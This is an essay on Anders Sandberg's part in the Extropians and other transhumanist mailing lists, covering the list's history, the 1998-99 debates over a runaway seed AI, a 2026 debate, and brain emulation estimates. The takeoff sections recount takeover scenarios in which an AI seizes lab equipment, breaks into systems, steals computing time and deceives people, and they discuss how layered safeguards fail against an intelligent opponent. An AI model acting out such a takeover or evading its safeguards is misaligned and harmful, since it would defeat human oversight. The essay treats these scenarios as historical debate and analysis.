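# Anders Sandberg on the Extropians and other transhumanist mailing lists, 1990s to early 2000s

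## The Extropians list and Sandberg's part in it

Anders Sandberg (born 1972) is a Swedish computational neuroscientist and futurist. As a student in Stockholm in the 1990s, he became one of the most active writers on the Extropians list, an email discussion list that the Extropy Institute ran from California. Most members were transhumanists, people who think it possible and desirable to use technology to overcome human biological limits. They argued about artificial intelligence, life extension, nanotechnology and, often, politics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also a member, later wrote in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the quality of such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best exchanges were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. He counted Sandberg among the "more thoughtful regulars" of the mid-nineties. Bostrom is a friendly source, since the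 two men went on to work together for many years.

### The list and the institute

Max More, a British-born philosopher, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and, by Bostrom's dates, founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More (1997) defined it in *Extropy Institute information* as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth, among other qualities. Sandberg raised the difficulty of measuring this in a March 1999 post, which asked how members should define extropy and "what units is it measured in", and passed on a friend's suggestion of money.

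The early movement had a strong libertarian streak. The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into a flat in Culver City, and called them "a science faction". In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a group that wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Max More moved away from this position over the years. Bostrom records that More replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society" in the movement's principles.

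The list seems to be slightly older than the institute. More's 1997 notice gives 1991 as its founding year, and More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, confirmed that "Perry" had started the list. Perry Metzger was a computer security specialist whom CryptoCoinsNews describes as an uncompromising libertarian. By 1997 anyone could join by emailing a one-line command to a mail program, and smaller regional lists served the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and the East Coast.

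As the list grew, Sandberg saw a need in December 1997 to diversify it, but he wanted to keep one main channel that reached most extropians so that the movement would stay cohesive. He called this "a tricky balance." Six months later, the Extropy Institute decided to split the list. More (1998), in *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, announced an open list, where even "anti-Extropians" could debate the basics, and a members-only list for people who already shared them. David McFadzean, the institute's electronic communications officer, managed both. In November 2000, after a run of personal attacks, the institute began asking new subscribers for a phone number and a fixed address, though it still did not moderate their posts. Technical problems stopped the old list, and in 2003 its members moved to a new one, extropy-chat, which continued after the institute closed in 2006.

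### What survives of the discussion

The public archive starts in mid-1996, so it lacks the list's first five years. James Wilson forwarded one weekly count from that period, *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (1994), to another mailing list. It shows 24 messages from 21 people, and Wilson joked that things had gone quiet since someone named Tim left. The archive's index, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, more than fifty a day. Subjects that month included computer proofs in mathematics, gun laws, genetically modified rice and the safety of tofu.

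In June 1999, the young AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky heard that nobody had archived five years of posts. Writing largely in capital letters, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, saying that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed at least a couple of others did too.

In March 2026, Boyd Kane put online a web interface to the list's archives. It holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors on the old list, and 256,000 messages with extropy-chat included. One longtime member puts the gap between the old archive and the new one at about a year and a half. Message dates are not always reliable. The August 2000 index includes messages dated July 1996 and February 2036, presumably because a few senders had set their computers' clocks wrong.

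Silence in the list's archive is poor evidence of agreement. In March 2000 Robert Bradbury, another regular, apologised for sending a batch of messages up to six months late. Sandberg (2000), in *Re: ExI-LIST: warning regarding subsequent posts*, used this as an excuse to answer some old posts he had been storing too. He wrote that he found it much easier to reply to a short post of middling quality than to a long, good one that required thought. The arguments he answered fastest may therefore not be the ones he rated highest.

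### The ideas and the people

Newcomers to the list had to learn a private vocabulary, most of it older than the list. The *Singularity* is the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's name for the change he expected once technology produces intelligence greater than human. The reasoning behind it goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Bostrom notes in his history that transhumanists never agreed about the Singularity.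 Some thought it likely, while others expected AI to bring no very sudden change.

A *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human mind. List members shortened the term to "SI" or wrote "Power", a word from Vinge's fiction.

On the list, "nanotechnology" meant what the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986), programmable machines the size of molecules that build things atom by atom. Such machines could turn coal into diamond or repair a frozen body, but they could also produce vast arsenals very quickly. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley held that such assemblers were impossible outside biology. Bostrom replied in 2005 that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he conceded that little of the work then receiving billions as "nanotechnology" resembled Drexler's vision.

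*Uploading* means moving a human mind into a computer. Bostrom describes three steps. The first is to scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under a microscope. The second is to reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of each type of neuron. The third is to run the resulting model on a powerful computer. If it works, memory and personality carry over, and the person lives on as software in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disputed, and still dispute, whether that is the same person.

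A *posthuman* is a descendant or successor of present humans and has abilities far beyond theirs. In Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More describes posthumans as having greater physical and cognitive powers, more refined emotions and the freedom to choose their own form. For this "morphological freedom" he cites his own 1993 work and a 2001 paper by Sandberg.

Several people recur in Sandberg's disputes. Robin Hanson is an economist who treated transhumanism chiefly as a forecast. Yudkowsky had left school to teach himself, and in those years he wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible; his now well-known fear of it came later. Bostrom, a Swede like Sandberg, had studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. Greg Burch's reply, *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created* (2001), preserves an October 2001 message for the institute's board that More copied to Bradbury's address,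 among others. Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on the early encryption program PGP and later on Bitcoin. Billy Brown, another regular, took part in the long 1998 discussion of the Singularity.

### Sandberg in Stockholm

The University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg* page lists a master's degree in computer science at Stockholm University from 1991 to 1997 and a doctorate from 1997 to 2003. His master's thesis was on recognising gestures with a neural network, and his doctoral thesis modelled memory with a type of artificial neural network. Anders Lansner supervised both theses. Sandberg's early posts came from nv91-asa@nada.kth.se, where the 91 matches the year he began his studies. By the end of 1999 he was writing from asa@nada.kth.se. He signed off "Towards Ascension!" from both addresses.

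Sandberg built small models of minds and brains for a living, as few others on the list did, and he wrote about the subject from that experience. In October 2000 he returned to the list after four months away, part of which he had spent at a month-long European course in computational neuroscience in Trieste. He reported in *Re: I'm ba-ack!* (2000) that everyone was still "debating AI, guns, death penalties and cryonics".

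Sandberg was an organiser as well as a writer. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (September 1999), Yudkowsky asked the list how institutes like ExI and Foresight get started, the year before he co-founded the Singularity Institute. Sandberg's reply, *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), describes the Swedish case. Felix Ungman ran a mailing list, people joined through friends or a young scientists' association, and in 1996 they turned it into a formal nonprofit. The members wrote a handbook, held courses and seminars, and organised the TransVision conference. Volunteers did nearly everything, "which keeps costs down but makes progress slow", so the group was setting up a small for-profit think tank, Aleph, through which members could earn money by writing and teaching.

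Sandberg chaired the Swedish association from 1996 to 2000, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Anders Sandberg*, and co-founded the think tank Eudoxa. *Hi from the new millennium* (1999), his New Year greeting, describes the association's members cheerfully drinking champagne. A week earlier, an article in the free newspaper *Metro* had presented transhumanism to about 270,000 readers.

People abroad knew him through the Transhuman Page, his website of texts and links. Nanotech Now's *Extropian Sites* lists it as "Transhumanist Resources", next to Ray Kurzweil's site. He later kept a blog, Andart, where he wondered whether "uploading ceremonies" might make radical changes easier to bear for the person changing and for everyone around them (Sandberg, 2004).

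Sandberg also helped with the movement's attempt to become respectable. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, in part to escape the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. Sandberg was one of more than twenty people who drafted its Transhumanist Declaration. Bostrom wrote the longer Transhumanist FAQ, but credits several people, including "the walking encyclopedia Anders Sandberg", with major parts and ideas. The association's *Journal of Transhumanism* published Sandberg's 1999 paper on planet-sized computers called Jupiter brains.

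### How he argued

Sandberg's *Re: Future Tech* (1997), a reply posted on 7 May, is a good example of his habits. A member had posted a list of dated forecasts from British Telecom and asked whether the company had gone "absolutely mad" in promising an artificial brain by 2037. Sandberg began by explaining where the story came from. The brain chip, the "Soulsucker 2000", had been a joke to end a talk, but some journalists took it for a real project and others copied them.

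Then he went through the forecasts, considering what already existed and what stood in the way of each. An artificial pancreas, forecast for 1999, was already under way. Personal health monitors, forecast for 2007, sounded hard to him without access to the bloodstream, so he sketched a sensor chip under the skin of the arm that would report to a combined clock and monitor. (Glucose sensors worn on the arm and read from a watch now do part of that job.) Bionic legs by 2015 depended on batteries, because people wouldn't trust a leg that might give out after a few hours. Underground cities by 2020 made no sense to him because skyscrapers are cheaper. He wrote that the household robot "is always 20 years into the future, just like fusion".

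British Telecom predicted that computers would overtake people in intelligence and creativity by 2015, and that machines would read thoughts and feed information into the brain by 2025. Sandberg replied only that this took a lot of assumptions, "but Hans Moravec agrees". Moravec is a roboticist well known for such predictions. Sandberg gave the leg battery more scrutiny. The post is a quick one, so it would be unfair to rely on it heavily, but a date for superhuman AI calls for the same engineering questions he asked about limbs and livers, and he didn't ask them here.

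He could be as critical of his own side. In April 2000 a member complained that the *Journal of Transhumanism* was too academic. Sandberg replied in *Re: Extropia* (2000) that "this is exactly the point", since the journal's founders had wanted peer review, correct citations and other scholarly standards, and other magazines served the general reader. He accepted that the journal and the movement leaned towards the natural sciences, and he thought this a real loss because people who want to transform themselves need psychology. But he called psychology "a hopeless mess of theories, useful tricks, hype" and untestable methods, and said it was hard to pick out the good parts. In December 1998 he had been similarly wary of Robert Anton Wilson, a countercultural author whom many extropians liked. He recommended Wilson as an eye-opener but said he "wouldn't trust him as a guide for a moment".

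In August 2001, Sandberg joined a discussion of what transhumanism is. Dan Clemmensen had written that the Singularity was a simple extrapolation of well-understood phenomena. The philosopher Mark Walker replied that transhumanism rests on an ethical aim, not a prediction, so someone who thought a posthuman future nearly certain but fought it to the end would not be a transhumanist. In *Re: origin of ideas, civilization, reading list* (2001), Sandberg first disagreed with Clemmensen, writing that the way intelligence amplification feeds on itself and interacts with culture and economics was "hardly simple or well-understood". He then proposed distinguishing radical futurism, the idea that the future will differ from the present in important ways, from transhumanism, the idea that some of those futures are good to strive for.

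The distinction mattered in practice because radical futurism was becoming common. Sandberg wrote that transhumanists had previously spent most of their effort persuading people that nanotechnology or cryonics was possible. Now they had to explain that many popular futures were *not* possible ("no clone armies!") and justify to outsiders why they wanted the ones that were. The same point came up a year later, when a member reported that white nationalists were reading the list. Sandberg answered in *Re: META: Our open list* (2002) that ideology matters, because if transhumanism means only a belief in transformative technology, then racists interested in eugenics are transhumanists too.

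He listened to outsiders more than many on the list did. On his return in October 2000, he reported that the objection to the Singularity that had worked best on the first-year students he lectured was that, if growth is exponential, the differences between those who go ahead and those who stay behind might be too. When another member could not see why this was persuasive, Sandberg warned against the "knee-jerk libertarian reaction" of blaming egalitarianism. He said there were deeper reasons, but it was too late at night to explain them and he would save them for a more careful analysis.

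According to Tom Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Sandberg had an interview in July 2005, moved to Oxford in January 2006 and took a desk at Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute. The university, however, lists his first Oxford post under the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. He stayed until the institute closed in April 2024 and wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

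## Whether one AI or nanotechnology project could leave everyone else behind

In 1998 and 1999 list members argued at length over whether the first group to build a self-improving AI, or working nanotechnology, would gain a lead that nobody could close. Yudkowsky and Billy Brown thought this was a real possibility with AI, while Sandberg thought it unlikely. Much of the argument grew out of a discussion that Robin Hanson organised because he found talk about the Singularity too wide-ranging to test the idea. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and 13 did, including Sandberg. Vinge replied, and the debate then moved to the Extropians list, where anyone could join in from 6 to 20 September 1998.

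### The case for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's argument depended on what he called a seed AI, a program built to improve its own code without limit. It could start below human level, provided it could program well enough to make itself slightly better. The improved version would then make the next improvement. On 18 September he told the list that, with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he could build an AI of transhuman scientific ability within five years. He said the Singularity would come "somewhere between one hour and one year later".

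Yudkowsky had illustrated the feedback by supposing that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson replied that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time hardware took to double. He also didn't expect that doubling the number of computer researchers next year would halve that time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum as an illustration of positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought.

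Hanson and Yudkowsky had already found their real disagreement on 8 September. Hanson argued from the long history of people becoming more capable that they make the easy improvements first, big wins are rare, and the whole economy improves together. Yudkowsky answered that no mind in that history had rewritten itself. He expected a seed AI to move in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to achieve the next one or does not. He offered little evidence, citing the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons and a few successes in the history of AI. His basic argument was "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

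Vinge was less certain than his admirers. When asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff first, but he ranked no Singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

Brown gave the most careful version of the fast case on 7 January 1999, after Sandberg had criticised a looser one. He called the objections of Sandberg "cogent", and said that he thought a runaway AI neither inevitable nor even the most likely outcome. It became a serious possibility only under six conditions:

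1. Humans can build an AI that writes software as well as a human does.
2. Nobody builds one until hardware much faster than the human mind exists, which he guessed would happen between 2010 and 2020.
3. The AI arrives before human intelligence enhancement gets going at a good rate.
4. Beings far more intelligent than humans can exist.
5. Higher intelligence does not take an extraordinary explosion in computing power. Doubling an AI's IQ might take 2, 10 or even 100 times the speed, but no worse than that sort of multiple.
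6. Slow, stupid beings can defeat a fast, smart one if they have more resources, but the advantage they need grows exponentially with the gap, until they have no chance.

Brown wrote that the problem goes away if any one of these conditions is dropped. If all six hold, the AI begins by programming like a human, but much faster, and gets through years of work in days or minutes. Then it learns to use its spare hardware to think better. Much of this depends on the second condition, which gives the first capable program a large stock of computing power that it has not yet learned to use.

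### Sandberg on growing gaps

Sandberg complained that people used "singularity" for three different things. The writer Damien Broderick set them out in his own comment for Hanson. In the *transcension*, people change into something unknowable through augmentation or uploading. The *inflexion point* is when progress is fastest, after which it slows. The *prediction horizon* is the date beyond which people today cannot foresee or understand much.

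Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of these ideas because it was the most overwhelming. He said that discussions stopped at the claim that nobody can predict anything after the Singularity, much as believers end an argument with the will of God, and that many people came away feeling helpless. Hanson quoted this remark and begged Vinge to disown the word "unknowable". Sandberg wrote in *The Singularity*, a page of links on his website, that the term had no clear definition, and described one of Yudkowsky's essays as "dramatic, original and somewhat irritating".

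In his comment for Hanson, Sandberg asked whether technology spreads between groups faster than the leaders pull away. If two groups grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between them stays the same, but the absolute gap grows exponentially. If the richer group can also afford more scientists and engineers, it grows faster, and the ratio increases too. Sandberg thought this was already happening between rich and poor countries. Researchers in many developing countries could not afford the important journals and seldom got published in them.

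He weighed this against the ways knowledge spreads from one group to others. Scientists publish, so even people who have contributed little can build on the latest results. Trade gives an advanced group a reason to teach others, who then become better customers and partners. People also adopt new products faster than they used to. Swedes still called the mobile phone the *yuppienalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear, a name from the years when only the rich had one, but by 1998 a sizeable share of the population owned one.

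He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, people specialise, and a single project may need specialists from many fields. A small group would have to hire those it lacked, and so would no longer be small. Dan Clemmensen had guessed in May that one person could set off the Singularity, but Sandberg put the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely "somewhere between the entire world economy and the population of a small nation".

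These points led him to the idea of a *dominant technology*, one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He set four requirements for it:

- No other technology can stop it, including simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing a rival.
- The owner can detect attempts to do so.
- The owner is clearly willing to use it, even if desperate groups might strike back irrationally.

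Sandberg argued that the United States had failed to leave everyone else behind with nuclear weapons because it could not control their development worldwide. He expected superintelligence and nanotechnology projects to fail in the same way, because each technology would emerge amid earlier research, competing groups and prototypes.

The nuclear case is less reassuring than he made it sound. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. That was partly a choice, and another owner might choose differently. How much protection competitors offer also depends on how quickly the leader could become unstoppable. A rival six months behind matters a great deal if that takes ten years, but hardly at all if it takes a week.

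Sandberg's argument was stronger on nanotechnology. People able to make powerful tiny devices would still have to work out how to make useful ones, whereas the usual scenario assumed that early users would race ahead with little further investment. He expected the technology to develop quickly and, because people would profit from selling it, to spread quickly too, with some restrictions for safety. Bostrom largely agreed about the design problem, writing in his comment that nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress but no singularity, since complex machines would still take years to design.

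Bostrom disagreed with Sandberg about superintelligence. He suspected that once it existed, there might not be several independent, competing agents, and he developed this view into the idea of the *singleton*, a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world. The values that a superintelligence's makers gave it would then matter most, because its technology would let it reshape the world to fit them. Max More's view was closer to Sandberg's. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", since even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms.

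### The "SI apotheosis"

The argument resumed on 6 January 1999 in a thread called "Paths to Uploading". Brown had predicted that if seed AIs were easy to make, one would become a superintelligence between 2010 and 2030, and that "it" would decide everyone's fate. Sandberg asked why Brown did not write "they". He expected AIs to grow into superintelligences at universities, companies, government projects and volunteer efforts around the world. He thought one godlike mind among ants was unlikely unless progress became extremely steep beyond some point, and in that case a second and a third would not be hard to make either. This last step is doubtful, because the second might be easy to make and still come too late.

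Brown answered that he expected hardware to match the brain several years before software did. He therefore thought the first self-improving AI that did not stall would go from transhuman to superintelligent in days. It would invent molecular assemblers, use somebody's automated laboratory to build one, and become "a full-grown Power" within hours.

Sandberg called this "the standard SI apotheosis scenario" and said it sounded to him "more like a Hollywood meme". It assumed that more processing power would make the AI smarter as well as faster, and that the process would take days, though Brown had given no reason why it shouldn't take milliseconds or centuries. It also assumed that no other AI would be standing guard, although Brown's own scenario implied a world able to build them. The AI would have to pick up any skill it needed and break into any system, and some laboratory would have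 to have its equipment online. Finally, a mind good at designing AI would have to be equally good at fooling people.

The next day Sandberg raised what is probably his best objection. He asked whether, if an AI of a given intelligence takes effort E to make, one twice as intelligent takes half of E, the same, twice as much, or E squared. Whether the takeoff speeds up or slows down depends on the answer. Suppose an AI twice as smart does twice as much work in a day. If every doubling of intelligence takes the same effort, each takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's sum. If each takes twice the effort of the one before, every doubling takes the same time. If each takes four times the effort of the one before, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the AI's improvement slows even if it works on nothing else.

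Brown posted his six conditions about two hours later. The fifth limits how much extra computing power higher intelligence needs, but not how much harder it is to design. Brown ended by asking whether Sandberg doubted the assumptions or the reasoning. Sandberg's posts from earlier that day suggest he doubted both. He had objected that Brown was "assuming what you want to prove", and that the first human-level AI might run more slowly than people, in which case people would do the research faster.

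Yudkowsky, who had joined in by then, thought the process would take milliseconds. He said "hours or days" only because people would otherwise dismiss him as exaggerating. He answered the point about rival AIs by saying that "in a supersaturated solution, the first crystal wins". Such a solution holds more dissolved material than is stable, so the first crystal to form grows quickly. Sandberg replied, "But in a solution filled with small crystals, none can grow".

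They disagreed just as sharply about what intelligence is good for. Yudkowsky held that skill is a poor substitute for smartness, since a modern person sent back a hundred thousand years would soon out-invent the local hunters. Sandberg replied that the traveller would win by already knowing about steam engines, and would still have trouble building one. He asked whether Yudkowsky would find more food than a stupid survivalist if the two were left on an island. He also laughed at the claim that adding neurons to a brain and integrating them would make people smarter, because "integrating" them was the whole problem.

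Yudkowsky also answered that an AI could look things up on the Internet. Sandberg was incredulous when Brown said much the same, and insisted that data, information, knowledge and ability are different things. The evidence since then favours Brown and Yudkowsky, because language models have learned a good deal of programming, mathematics and general knowledge from text, much of it from the Internet.

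Sandberg thought a guard could be less clever than the intruder, and gave Brown the example of a watchdog. He expected an AI that stole computing time across the net to behave like a huge virus. He had seen a neural network that could recognise unusual behaviour by a computer's users, and he thought simple programs could raise the alarm so that people could cut the connection. Yudkowsky claimed that human actions would have little influence on the outcome. Sandberg replied that positive feedback amplifies small differences, so what people do beforehand matters more, and he argued for trying to write the rules instead of betting on the outcome.

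Sandberg's objections came from a dislike of the mood on the list. He told Brown he was disturbed by the "faith" many put in the Singularity, which he called "just one wild prediction among many". Nine days later, a member sorted everyone by whether they thought the Singularity was inevitable and whether they wanted it. Sandberg asked about people like himself, who did not think it was inevitable and had no view on whether they wanted it.

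### Designed minds and evolved ones

In January 2001 Sandberg took up the question of returns again, this time with a model. He imagined a program that searches for a better replacement for itself, which then searches for its own replacement, and so on. If the search has no regularities to exploit, each improvement is harder to find than the last, and progress slows to a logarithmic curve.

Yudkowsky objected that the real world is full of regularities, and that intelligence works by exploiting them. He added that blind evolution had not slowed down over time, so deliberate self-improvement should be exponential or better. Sandberg accepted the first point but disputed the second. He argued that simulations of artificial life do slow down, and that extinction rates over the past half-billion years seem to fall roughly in inverse proportion to time, as they would if species found improvements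 ever more slowly. Bursts such as the Cambrian explosion came when a new kind of body plan evolved, and they soon faded. This pattern is fairly close to the breakthroughs and bottlenecks in Yudkowsky's own account.

Sandberg's conclusion was narrower than his earlier criticism. An AI that improves itself only among algorithms, which he called "transcendence in a box", would probably get nowhere. One that learns from the real world might do well, but would have to wait for slow physical events. Nobody could yet say how much better deliberate design was than evolution at building brains, though he thought researchers could find out. He seems to have underrated the first kind of AI, since some of the largest advances of 2026 came in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer without an experiment. However, those systems had first learned from a great deal of human writing,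 so they did not start from algorithms alone.

### What the dispute turned on

Three quantities separate the two sides: the returns to self-improvement, the size of the smallest self-sufficient group, and the speed at which technology spreads.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, offers some evidence on returns. It estimated the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster towards the end, and the best model had reached around an hour. A steady doubling looks most like the middle answer to Sandberg's question about effort, while a quickening one would be closer to Yudkowsky's sum. Seven months is very fast by ordinary standards, but far slower than Brown's days.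 Task length is not the same as intelligence, however, and companies have also been spending more each year, so the trend does not show how much of the progress comes from AI improving AI.

Sandberg's expectation that the group would be large looks like his strongest point. The companies behind the leading models spend and borrow heavily to build data centres, and they depend on the world economy for money and chips. Brown's hoard of idle hardware did not appear. But Sandberg's reasoning has weakened, because he thought a project would have to hire specialists in every field, and one model can now supply much of what they know.

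Technology has also spread fast. Several companies have AI models of similar strength, and the best models that anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by some months. No single project seems to have left the others behind, but the same lag would matter much more if progress sped up. Nobody has built Drexler's general assembler, so the nanotechnology half of the question remains untested.

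### The debate of January 2026

Sandberg and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on 9 January 2026, in an online discussion with Max More and the futurist Natasha Vita-More. Vita-More's invitation, *AI and Human Change* (2025), described it as an unscripted conversation between four old friends. Yudkowsky still believed in the Singularity's power but had reversed his view of its value. In 1998 he had warned readers that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". Now he wanted a global ban on building superintelligence, and according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he was prepared to see the United States and China bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

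The other speakers preferred the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each safeguard has holes but a threat gets through only where the holes line up. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, attributes this position chiefly to Sandberg. He granted that such defenses eventually fail and said the practical question was whether people could build enough layers. He argued that nuclear weapons need control from the top, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check, and that AI might lie somewhere in between.

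This is the 1999 watchdog argument with more watchdogs, and it has the same weakness. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all three fail at once one time in a thousand. But the failures are not independent when an intelligent opponent is looking for a way through all three. Yudkowsky held that any superintelligence whose makers do not understand its workings will end in disaster, so approximate safety is not enough. More answered that delay has victims too, because people are dying of ageing and AI might prevent it. He also doubted that many AIs with different training would all turn against humanity.

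The discussion also produced a small dispute about who originated the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Mindplex reports that Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he might have originated it, whereas Stellar Moments mentions only Yudkowsky's claim. Yudkowsky had made the same claim in a podcast interview, transcribed in *MIRI's transcript of Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018)*, and the written evidence supports him. The earliest known example is from the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, and LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, a wiki entry on the forum that Yudkowsky founded, credits him with it. Bostrom used paperclips in a paper the same year. Sandberg may still be right, because the archive would not include a conversation.

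The two published versions differ in what goes wrong. Bostrom described programmers who make a mistake in the goal they give the machine. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Bostrom had used the underlying idea before either version, in his 1998 comment for Hanson, where he imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

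## Uploading, identity and what should survive of humanity

The thread "Paths to Uploading" began with the question of how to copy a mind into a computer, five days before Sandberg and Brown argued in it over runaway AI. Brown (1999) reasoned that uploading needs fast computers, good scanners and knowledge of the brain, and that a sensible forecast assumes all three advance together. The usual proof that uploading is possible assumes no knowledge of how the brain works and simulates everything. Brown said nobody would ever do it that way, because biologists would learn more about the brain while engineers built the enormous computer. He thought a simulation of every cell from its biochemistry was unlikely for much the same reason.

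### How detailed the model must be

On 4 January Brown told another member, Bryan Moss, that people would be able to upload into a higher-level model "long, long" before computers could run a fine-grained one, and that only "a few paranoid types" would wait for the detailed version. Sandberg objected that nobody knew how to scan the information in a head. A scanner could detect only physical things, such as the types, connections and firing of neurons, and these were "highly variable and individual". Anyone who wanted a high-level model of a particular mind would have to derive it from that low-level record.

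This shows that an uploader needs detailed data, but not quite that the detailed model has to run, since someone could scan a brain finely and then simplify the result. To simplify safely, though, they would need to know which details to drop, and the obvious way to find out is to run a detailed model beside a simpler one and compare them. Brown expected mainstream neurobiologists to produce the simpler models anyway, as an extension of their existing work.

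The next day Sandberg (1999) said he doubted that a simulation had to model every molecule. Brown had guessed that doing so for a few hundred cells might take 10²⁰ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which Sandberg agreed was far out of reach. If single molecules mattered that much, he argued, the slightest disturbance would make people "wildly unstable". An action potential, the electrical pulse a neuron sends, moves around 10⁵ ions, and he took this to be the smallest scale that matters, apart from a few especially important molecules.

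Sandberg estimated that a fair simulation of one cell would take perhaps 10 MIPS, or 10⁷ instructions per second. He gave no total for the brain, but at that rate its roughly 10¹¹ neurons would take 10¹⁸ instructions per second. He warned that the computing power needed depends on the level of detail. Modellers divide a neuron into compartments, short stretches that each have a single voltage, and a real neuron would probably need many thousands of them.

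By this point Sandberg and Brown agreed about a good deal. Both thought it should eventually be possible to model each neuron's computation without modeling its chemistry. Sandberg wondered whether people could upload themselves into "integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up incoming signals and send a pulse when the total passes a threshold. He was more cautious about Brown's suggestion of replacing the senses with ordinary software, because signals from the eye mix with signals from higher visual areas before they reach the primary visual cortex, leaving no clear boundary where the software could take over.

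Nine years later he returned to the question in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. It sets out eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum physics. Lower levels need much less understanding of how the brain works but far more computing power. The table lists five of the levels, with the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power for each, on an optimistic and a cautious trend.

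| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their pulses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages, ions and currents in each compartment | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

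An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about higher-level models, and two thought the first emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. Level 4 happens to match the illustrative calculation from 1999. At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom gave each neuron 10⁴ compartments and allowed about 10⁷ operations per second for each compartment, as many as Sandberg had once allowed for a whole cell.

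The roadmap also turned his remark about instability into an explicit assumption, called scale separation. At some level of detail, the larger and slower processes must not depend on exactly what the smaller and faster ones do. A computer has this property because its logic does not depend on the path of each electron, but a turbulent fluid lacks it. If the brain lacks it too, whole brain emulation is infeasible. The roadmap conceded that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so the separation cannot occur at a very coarse level of detail. It also repeated Sandberg's position from the old argument with Brown, that early emulations might need more detail than later ones because nobody would yet know what to leave out.

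By their trends, a billion dollars would have bought the hardware for level 4 in about 2008 or, on the more cautious trend, 2023. The cautious trend was nearly right, since Frontier, an American supercomputer, reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of a long technical review, calls experimental data the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody had yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at single-cell resolution. The summary estimates that brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could be emulated within the decade for a few hundred million dollars, but that emulating a human brain would cost tens of billions and is at least about a decade away.

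Even a complete wiring diagram would not be enough to emulate a brain. The roadmap points out that some synapses, the junctions between neurons, are "silent" but look just like working ones under an electron microscope, so a scanner would also have to detect particular receptor molecules. Mapping the wiring is expensive too. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing.

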